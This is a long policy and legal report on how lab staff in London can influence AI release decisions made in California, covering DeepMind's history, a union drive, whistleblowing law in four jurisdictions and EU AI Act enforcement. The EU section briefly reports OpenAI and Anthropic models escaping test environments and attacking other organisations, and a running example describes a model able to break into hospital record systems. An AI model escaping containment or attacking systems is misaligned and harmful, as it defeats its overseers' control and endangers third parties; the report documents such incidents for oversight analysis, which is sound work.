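DeepMind's health business shows more clearly how local oversight can end when headquarters takes over a product. The lab had developed Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with kidney problems, and in 2016 it appointed an independent panel to review its health work and publish criticisms. In November 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division run from California. The panel then closed. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British unit, and that such a panel was unlikely to suit a global one.

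### Seven years of negotiation

DeepMind's leaders also tried to get a separate legal structure. In 2017, they told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to turn the lab into a "global interest company", partly independent of Google. One proposal was to use a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because the founders thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology.

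The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis had told staff the month before. The founders had originally asked for a check on Google, but he said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work.

Money probably explains much of this. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year its parent waived about £1.1 billion of its debt. Most of its revenue came from other parts of the group. DeepMind depended on Google far more than Google depended on it, so it had little power in Ambos and Birkinshaw's sense. The founders could threaten to resign, and their departure would have hurt Google, but to start a new lab they would have needed another source of money and computing power on the same scale.

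During these years the London lab still had considerable freedom over its own research. It spent years predicting the shapes of proteins, and in 2021 it released AlphaFold and a large database of predictions free of charge. But its autonomy as a subsidiary gave it no say over what Google put into its search engine.

### The merger with Google Brain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's executives needed a competitor. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, whose leaders mostly worked in California. Hassabis became head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai.

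Google then moved more product work into the lab. The team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, joined in October 2024, and the teams that provide Gemini to outside developers followed in early 2025. In 2024, Google also moved some of its responsible-AI staff to the lab to bring people working on safeguards closer to those building the models.

Hassabis therefore has much more influence over Google's products than he had in 2021. He gained what Bouquet and Birkinshaw called weight, because the company could no longer compete without what his lab made. But he gave up the independence he had sought for seven years, and a lab with products to launch is under more commercial pressure than one that studies proteins.

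Some of the senior jobs also moved to California or were already there. In June 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect, with the task of getting Gemini into products faster. He moved from London to California for the job. Josh Woodward, who took over the Gemini app in April 2025, already worked there. Computer Weekly counted about a dozen offices for the lab across North America and Europe.

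If the evaluator who found the hospital flaw worked at Google DeepMind, she might be able to walk to Hassabis's office. But most of the executives preparing a Gemini launch would be eight hours behind her, as Anthropic's executives would be if she worked there. She would need Hassabis, or someone close to him, to take up her case with them, so having him in the same city would help her only if he agreed with her.

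### From a pledge to a Pentagon contract

Google's staff won their best-known victory over military work in 2018, when thousands of them objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. This is strong evidence that employees can change a company's policy. But the protest spread across Google's whole workforce, most of which was in the United States, so it is weak evidence about the influence of staff in London.

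London staff were more prominent in the next dispute. In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the lab, signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts, according to Time magazine. The letter cited reports that Google sold cloud computing and AI to the Israeli military. The signatories asked the lab's leaders to investigate, cut off military users and create a body to prevent future military use. By August, Time reported, Google had done none of these things. Google replied that its contract with the Israeli government did not cover sensitive or classified military work.

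In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote the public explanation. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. Moving headquarters to London would not have solved the problem for staff who objected, because Hassabis, the chief executive in their own building, publicly defended the change.

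By early May 2026 the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies, including Google, for "lawful use" of their technology in the military. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google employees had signed an open letter condemning the deal. Google went ahead with it. In April, Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider had said the company was proud to support national security and agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

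Anthropic was not among the seven companies, because it had quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. This suggests the views of a company's leaders matter more to such a contract than protests by its staff, wherever they work.

American employees have done no better than British ones in these later disputes. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins at its New York and California offices over the Israeli contract. The California protesters were only a few miles from headquarters, so distance doesn't explain much of London's failure. A likelier reason is that by 2024 Google had more to lose by refusing military work than in 2018, since its competitors were willing to take it.

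These disputes also differ from an argument about a safety flaw, because no test can settle whether Google should sell AI to an army. The two sides may agree on every fact and still want opposite things. According to Crawford and Sobel's theory, advice has the least influence in that situation. The military record therefore probably understates how much London's evaluators can influence an ordinary release.

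### The request for a union

The union campaign began after Google dropped the pledge in 2025. In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite wrote to Google asking it to voluntarily recognise them as representatives of the lab's London staff.

The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that the 98 per cent vote in favour of unionising at DeepMind came from employees who already belonged to the union's technology branch, though headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's staff. Google's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize", which was right if it meant a vote of all the staff concerned. Neither side has published how many members the unions have at the lab.

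Google refused the request on 19 May but offered to negotiate through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend by agreement. The talks failed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED article, reported that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had handed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and listened to employees on both sides.

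Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that staff would vote "soon". The organisers expect a ballot in the coming months, but their application only asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for one. Nothing made public by early December shows that the committee had ordered a ballot.

The committee's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out several steps that come first. A panel of three has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application, which it can do only if at least 10 per cent of the staff concerned belong to the unions. If Google and the unions then disagree about which staff to include, they have 20 working days to negotiate, and the panel has ten more to decide. Counting from 12 November and allowing for Christmas, these steps would last until about 12 January 2027. The panel can extend each step, but an early agreement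 would shorten the process.

The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by the same two unions against Google UK, which could complicate this one. Once the committee accepts an application, it can't accept another from the same union for substantially the same group of workers for three years. The earlier application would therefore block the new one only if the committee had accepted it and it covered much the same staff.

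### Who would the union represent?

Estimates of the number of staff involved are fairly close. The CWU spoke in May of more than 1,000 workers at the London offices, and Steinhorn gave a figure of 1,200. WIRED, which saw the November application, reported roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles". The application is the best guide to what the unions are now asking for, but the final number will depend on which group the two sides agree on or the committee approves. Google must also give the committee a list of the workers in that group.

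For safety, which jobs the union would cover matters more than whether it would cover 1,000 or 1,200 people. The lab has about 2,000 staff in Britain, so a union for product-focused roles might represent only half of them. It would probably include a researcher who builds safeguards for the Gemini app, but might not include one who studies the inner workings of models. The exact boundary isn't public, and the committee can change it, but a successful campaign could still leave out some of London's safety researchers.

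The unions need less support to win than they would have needed a year earlier. Under the old rules, a union had to show that most of the workers were likely to favour recognition before it could get a ballot, and then win the votes of at least 40 per cent of eligible workers. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice, says both requirements ended on 6 April 2026. In a group of 1,200, the unions would once have needed at least 480 votes, but now 301 are enough if 600 people vote. The committee can also recognise a union without a ballot if more than half of the group are already members. If the unions lose, they can't try again with the same group for three years.

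Another recent change in the law has already affected Google's offices. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that, after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces, Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit staff at sites including King's Cross. A host country can evidently change what a foreign company allows in its local offices, though this right doesn't extend to the company's products.

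### Pay, hours and holidays

A union that wins recognition through the committee has a right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The employer must also consult it about training. Recognition does not give the union a right to negotiate over which customers may use Gemini or whether a new version is safe to release.

The organisers want much more. They told colleagues in an email that "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed", and they intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Steinhorn reported that Google's legal argument is that they can't negotiate over contracts and technologies. When Google refused recognition in May, it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", in a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

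Google is right about what the law requires, but the law also lets an employer and a union agree to bargain about other subjects. Google could therefore accept an ethics clause, and the unions' task is to give it a reason to.

Their most promising demand is for a right of moral refusal, which would let an employee decline certain projects on ethical grounds. Because it concerns what an employee must do for a salary, it is much closer to an ordinary employment matter than a demand to cancel a contract is. Its effect on deployment could be small, though. If a London engineer declined to adapt Gemini for an army, a manager could give the job to someone in California. Google would have to change its plans only if the people who refused were too numerous or too skilled to replace in time.

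The unions have also asked for an independent ethics body to oversee the company. DeepMind's founders thought they had won something similar in 2014. Their experience suggests that a new board would need a public list of members, rules that cover current products, and powers that still apply when a team moves to another division.

Even ordinary bargaining over hours might help safety staff a little. If a union negotiated limits on night and weekend work before launches, managers would have to allow more time for testing or hire more evaluators. But they could also send the tests to another country, which would reduce London's role.

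The staff have leverage mainly because Google would struggle to replace them. Employees told Steinhorn that managers worry about resignations and that the lab has not laid anyone off in years. One researcher, Sofia Liguori, resigned because she believed the lab's military contracts lacked proper human oversight of automated attacks, and she then criticised the company publicly. One departure rarely threatens a project, though a hundred might. But people who leave give up their chance to influence the next decision from inside, and the most worried researchers are probably the first to go.

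Liguori also said that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, though she did not think one was close. British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract could be unprotected, and Google could ask a court to stop it. A strike for the right to refuse certain work would be more likely to qualify for protection. Since the merger, Google also has many people in California who could keep Gemini running during a strike.

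This leverage may not last. Some of the organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

The organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their campaign. The law would allow it, since the procedure is open to workers at any employer with a workforce of at least 21. But a safety team of 60 would be a minority in most groups the committee might approve, and colleagues in sales may care more about pay than about model safeguards.

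### Decisions that London may have changed

Failed protests usually become public because the people who lose have a reason to talk to reporters, but successful warnings may never be reported. DeepMind's public history therefore makes the London office look less influential than it is, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

By Google's own account, the lab has a substantial role. Google DeepMind says that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and that Legg leads a second council that deals with extreme risks from AGI. The lab also wrote the Frontier Safety Framework. According to Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, people outside the team that built the model ran the final safety tests, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results to inform the release decision.

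This is a better position than most satellite office advisers have, since some of the reviewers are lab leaders. But Google did not disclose whether the council had requested changes to Gemini 1.5 or had ever delayed a model, so its reviews are not yet evidence of influence.

SynthID comes closer to a documented success. It places a hidden watermark in AI-generated images so that software can identify them later. Google DeepMind introduced it in August 2023, and Google has since extended it to text, audio and video in several products. So a safety tool from the London lab changed how Google deployed its models. It is less certain that the lab changed Google's decision to watermark, because Google and other AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Google would probably have adopted some kind of watermark anyway, though perhaps later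 or in a worse form.

Staff have also recently won a concession on their terms of employment. After employees protested against a lifelong ban on criticising the company, Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn reported that the company was also looking at changing existing contracts. Here the connection between the protest and Google's response is fairly clear. Google also conceded very little compared with giving up a military contract or postponing Gemini.

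## What can a researcher abroad do after being overruled?

A researcher abroad who has been overruled can report the decision inside her company, take it to a regulator, or resign and speak publicly. These steps are more likely to protect her job or inform the public than to change the launch. There is no public record of anyone in a satellite office using them to change a model's release.

Suppose executives in San Francisco have read the London evaluator's report on the hospital flaw and decided to launch on schedule anyway. She has about a week left before the launch.

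### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes an internal process for reporting possible violations of the policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and can choose among recipients who include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

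Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. If an investigation confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The route around the Responsible Scaling Officer is valuable because the officer is one of the two people who approve launches. It also lets a London researcher reach a director without going through her manager or knowing anyone in San Francisco. But the quarterly update will probably come too late if she has only a week left before launch, and the prompt update comes only after the company has agreed that she is right.

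Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting and retaliation, which it revised internally in February 2026 and published in March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally should be especially useful abroad, since a researcher in London has fewer colleagues nearby who know how the company usually interprets its rules.

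This policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, pointed out that it is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other company policies, which AIWI described as not yet public, cover lawbreaking and other misconduct. Outside research partners and testing organisations can apparently also use the channel.

The evaluator's main difficulty is that she may have no breach to report, because the policy lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer overrule her. She would have a valid complaint if a manager had removed her comments from a Risk Report before it reached those two officials, or if the company had weakened a classifier described in its last Risk Report without recording the change.

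The breaches Anthropic has made public were procedural. In a 2024 internal review, the company found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so staff would not have to rush. A company can therefore respond to a reported breach by changing the rule without changing its models.

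Staff can sometimes help bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report has such an omission, and Anthropic expects employees who have read the full version to point it out. A London researcher who disagrees with the company's overall judgement therefore needs to persuade only one of the four, and two of them are outside management. This won't help with the hospital flaw in the next week, but it could affect a later decision.

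### Reporting at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can use it to report suspected violations of the law or company policy, including through an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework directs employees to the same process if they are worried about a possible breach of the framework or how the company is implementing it. The second ground seems broader than Anthropic's. An evaluator could argue that leaders implemented the framework badly by dismissing her test, even if they followed each step, though someone with authority would still have to agree.

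Google's Code of Conduct forbids retaliation and gives staff a general helpline. Google also says it has internal channels for AI safety concerns, but it has released much less detail than Anthropic about who receives these reports and when directors hear of them.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to have an anonymous internal process for certain safety reports. Developers must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law doesn't clearly require companies to open this process to staff abroad, though running one system for everybody is probably easier than excluding them.

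### Contracts that restrict criticism

A non-disparagement clause forbids an employee from criticising the company. Anthropic promises not to use such clauses against employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone who has signed an agreement containing one may still raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists. Because the promise concerns criticism, a researcher may still have to keep technical secrets. She could say that she thought a launch was reckless, but she might not be allowed to publish the test that convinced her.

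OpenAI used to have much harsher exit agreements, under which departing staff could lose valuable shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause. When journalists revealed this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the clause.

In London, Google DeepMind's contracts came under dispute in November 2026 after the Washington Post examined one that permanently banned an employee from criticizing the company, even after leaving. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clauses, and some posted emojis alluding to Orwell's *1984*. Two employees told the Post anonymously that the clauses made it harder to warn the public about AI. One said that if the ban was unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in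 Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

Google replied that it does not enforce the ban against former employees and had removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts. A spokesperson said that "we've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Existing contracts did not change, and staff want Google to amend them too.

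Deleting a clause protects researchers better than promising not to enforce it, because a future manager could withdraw the promise more easily than restore the clause. Google's concession also applies only after someone leaves, so a researcher who stays may still risk her job by criticising a launch in public.

Under British law, these contracts can't prevent a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. But she has to judge in advance whether her statement is protected, and could face a lawsuit from one of the world's richest companies if she is wrong. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military work, told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had been prepared for dismissal but thought the risk of being sued was "different".

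### The same warning in four cities

Whistleblowing law protects people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but the protection depends heavily on where they work. Four researchers, one each in London, Dublin, Zurich and San Francisco, could give the same warning about the hospital flaw, lose their jobs for it, and have different legal protection.

| Workplace | Main protection | Outside body for AI safety reports | Possible remedy |
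|---|---|---|---|
| London | Employment Rights Act 1996 | None designated, as of 2025 | Compensation with no upper limit |
| Dublin | Protected Disclosures Act 2014 and EU rules | The EU's AI Office or Irish authorities | Up to five years' pay |
| Zurich | General employment law | None designated | Up to six months' pay |
| San Francisco | SB 53 and older California law | California's attorney general or a federal authority | Court orders, damages and legal fees |

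**London.** British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several problems, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The last category is useful to the evaluator because she doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. She could argue that launching a model that can break into hospital record systems is likely to endanger patients. But she would need to reasonably believe that harm is probable, because tribunals have required more than a possibility.

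British law can also protect employees who report a danger in another country or a breach of foreign law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so breaking one of those frameworks is illegal. A London employee who reported such a breach to her manager could be protected under British law, even if SB 53 itself didn't protect her. But Anthropic keeps separate documents for some legal requirements, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically breach SB 53.

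A researcher's disclosure to her own employer is the easiest kind to protect. Britain also has a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, who can receive disclosures on particular subjects. The Information Commissioner, for example, takes reports about data protection. In 2025 the list had no entry for AI safety, and the AI Security Institute was not on it.

If the evaluator told the institute or a newspaper, she would therefore normally have to meet a stricter test. She would have to reasonably believe that her information was substantially true, and not be acting for personal gain. She would also usually need to have told her employer first or have a good reason not to. The disclosure would have to be reasonable in the circumstances, and a tribunal would consider whom she told and how serious the danger was. She would have a much stronger case if she described the flaw to a suitable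 official than if she posted working attack prompts online.

If the company dismissed the researcher, she could ask a tribunal within seven days to keep her contract in force until the full hearing. This could preserve her salary, but the tribunal could not order the company to delay the model's release.

**Dublin.** Irish law also covers dangers to health and safety and doesn't require the worker to show that her disclosure was in the public interest. It implements the EU Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act.

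The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who thinks her company's safeguards are inadequate can therefore report them as a possible breach of the law. The AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the office's staff can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's name.

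The researcher doesn't have to report internally first. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the law covers it. If she goes to the press, the directive generally protects her only if she has reported to the authorities without an adequate response, or if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. An authority normally has three months, or up to six in justified cases, to tell her what it has done, and the hospital model would have been on sale for most of that time.

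If she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another reason for treating her that way. This helps her considerably, because a company can easily describe a dismissal as a reorganisation.

**Zurich.** Switzerland is outside the EU and has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies; its parliament rejected one in 2020. Employees have duties of loyalty and confidentiality, and Swiss courts expect them to report concerns first to the employer, then to the authorities, and to the public only as a last resort.

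A Swiss court can find that dismissing a whistleblower was abusive, but the dismissal still stands. To claim compensation, the researcher must object in writing before her notice period ends, and she can receive at most six months' pay. She could send a report to the EU's AI Office, but the EU whistleblower directive wouldn't protect her in a Swiss court. Swiss criminal law also restricts giving business secrets to foreign authorities, so she should see a lawyer before sending technical documents to Brussels or California.

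**San Francisco.** California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but a product engineer who notices a safety flaw may not. An older state law protects employees in general when they report violations of the law.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out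 without meaningful human oversight.

The hospital flaw might not meet that standard. An attack on one widely used record system could plausibly harm more than 50 patients, but the evaluator had to guide the model with persistent prompting, so the company could argue that a human was overseeing it. Her colleague in London could rely on a likely danger to a single patient. For this warning, British law may therefore offer more protection than the AI safety law of the state where the decision was made.

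### Claims that cross a border

A company can't avoid British employment law just because it is based abroad. In *Crofts v Veta*, decided in 2006 together with *Lawson v Serco*, the House of Lords considered pilots who worked for a Hong Kong subsidiary of Cathay Pacific. It held that they could bring unfair dismissal claims in Britain because they were based at Heathrow, even though they spent much of their time in the air.

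An AI researcher who works every day near King's Cross has an even clearer case. It makes little difference that her manager lives in California or that an executive there decided to dismiss her. But if she moves permanently to San Francisco, she will usually lose her British protection, because the judges said people who live and work abroad can use the British law only in exceptional circumstances.

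American courts have been reluctant to extend whistleblower protection to people working abroad. Ruben Carnero, an Argentine, worked for Latin American subsidiaries of Boston Scientific, a medical device company based in Massachusetts. He told the parent company that the subsidiaries had inflated their sales figures, and lost his job. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled against him because Congress had given no clear sign that the protection applied outside the United States.

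That ruling doesn't settle what SB 53 means, because SB 53 is a state law. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees in other countries either, and California's courts also presume that state laws don't apply outside the state unless legislators indicate otherwise. A London researcher could argue that executives in San Francisco planned the retaliation, so the unlawful act took place in California. The argument is reasonable, but she would be unwise to depend on it when she has a much safer claim at home.

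A researcher in Britain can still write to California's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. She can also send information to the EU's AI Office without living in the EU. In either case, her protection against dismissal would come mainly from British law, which sets a stricter test for disclosures outside the company than for internal ones. She should therefore report internally first and keep a dated record of what she said. Even a single email to her manager could later help her show that going to a foreign regulator was reasonable.

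### Resigning and speaking publicly

A researcher who resigns can speak more freely but loses access to the model. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI labs to operate more like nuclear plants.

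An OpenAI safety leader who had written the safety reports for 12 launches resigned, mainly blaming the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next rather than a missing rule (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Reporting channels are poorly suited to a complaint like his, because a company can follow every rule and still hurry. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. There is no public evidence that his resignation changed a launch.

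Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried almost every internal route before he left. He spent two months trying to prevent Google's Pentagon contract, according to a post quoted by Fortune (2026). *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how he had lunch with Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, messaged the chief executive directly and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but it then signed the contract. A researcher in London might have found it harder to reach senior people, but Turner's experience gives little reason to think that reaching them would have helped.

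Liguori protested in stages too. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about Google's work with Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, by combining sick leave with holiday. She resigned in October with a letter to the lab. Her public criticism led British colleagues to check their own contracts, which led to Google's concession on the lifetime ban. She did not get Google to give up either military contract.

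Leaving can be more difficult in London than in San Francisco because of non-compete clauses, which stop someone from joining a rival for a period after resigning. Such clauses are legal in Britain if they are reasonable, but California doesn't enforce them. Google DeepMind has used clauses of up to 12 months, usually while still paying the person's salary, according to former employees whose accounts HR Grapevine (2025) summarised. Some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California to escape these clauses, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*.

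The salary makes a year away from work affordable, but a safety researcher's knowledge of current models may be out of date by the end of it. She also can't quickly move to a more careful company, which weakens her threat to resign. The threat is strongest just before a launch that depends on her, and probably does more good in private, while executives can still change the plan without embarrassment.

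The closest documented case of staff changing a decision is still the 2018 protest against Project Maven. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The decision was about a customer contract, which Google could let expire without withdrawing a product from the market.

Some reports about a model may have succeeded without outsiders knowing, since Anthropic does not have to publish its quarterly updates to the board. But the evaluator can't rely on precedents she doesn't know about, and she has no time to collect 4,000 signatures. If she has found no breach to report, her best hope in the remaining week is probably still to ask the Responsible Scaling Officer for the classifier.

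## Can European Union regulators reach a release decision taken in California?

EU regulators can demand evidence about a model, order changes to it and keep it off the EU market, even if everyone who approved its release works in San Francisco, but they can't stop the company from launching the same model outside the EU. So far they have delayed several chatbots in Europe and changed how those products handle personal data. There is no public case of an EU regulator on its own making an AI company change a model's safeguards worldwide.

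### Selling, having an office, and deciding

A law can apply to a foreign company because the company sells into a territory, has an establishment there (a stable presence such as an office or subsidiary), or makes the relevant decisions there. The EU's AI Act and its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), use these grounds for different purposes.

| Rule | What brings a company within it |
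|---|---|
| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market |
| GDPR, for a company with an EU office | Using personal data in the context of that office's activities |
| GDPR, for a company without one | Offering services to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour |
| GDPR's choice of lead regulator | Deciding, at an office in the EU, why and how to use the data |
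| AI Office inspections of premises | Having business premises in the EU |

None of these rules depends on where a company approves a model's release. Only the rule on personal data takes into account where a decision is made, and it does so to determine which European regulator takes the lead.

### How the AI Act applies to a Californian company

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission's announcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists cyber offence and loss of control among the systemic risks. The law therefore covers findings like the London evaluator's hospital flaw.

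A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before selling a model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. It doesn't have to employ any engineers or take part in release decisions, and a specialist law firm can do the job. But if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why.

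The EU regulator for these models is the AI Office, whose enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Full enforcement starts a year later for models that were on sale before August 2025, as PPC Land noted, but the labs' newest models all came out after that date.

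*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the AI company gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would show what the testers tried. An official in Brussels could have better access to the model than many of the company's safety researchers in London.

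American export law could prevent Anthropic from giving the AI Office its model weights. Under an order like the one in June, Anthropic would first need an American licence. Without one, it might have to choose between a fine in Europe and breaking American law. The EU rules do not resolve this conflict.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

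The Commission could in principle stop the European launch of the hospital model within the evaluator's ten days, but it is unlikely to act in time. Somebody would have to tell the AI Office about the flaw, because the Act has no general system of approval before launch that would give its staff a reason to look. The staff would then have to reproduce the attack and draft a legal order.

### What the AI Office has done so far

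The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

The first real test of the EU's reach came when OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss losses of control. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead the office to test a model itself.

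People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in early December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dated the requests about the breaches to October, about three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator working at that speed can influence the next model but is too slow to affect a launch that is a week away.

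In September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 6 December, the Commission had not publicly used any of those powers or fined anyone under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Understaffing may be part of the reason. The Commission began enforcement with a new team of 38, according to McNeil (2026), and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Anthropic reportedly has more safety researchers than that in London alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

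### What changed in the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July, mainly to give companies more time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring and in medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule.

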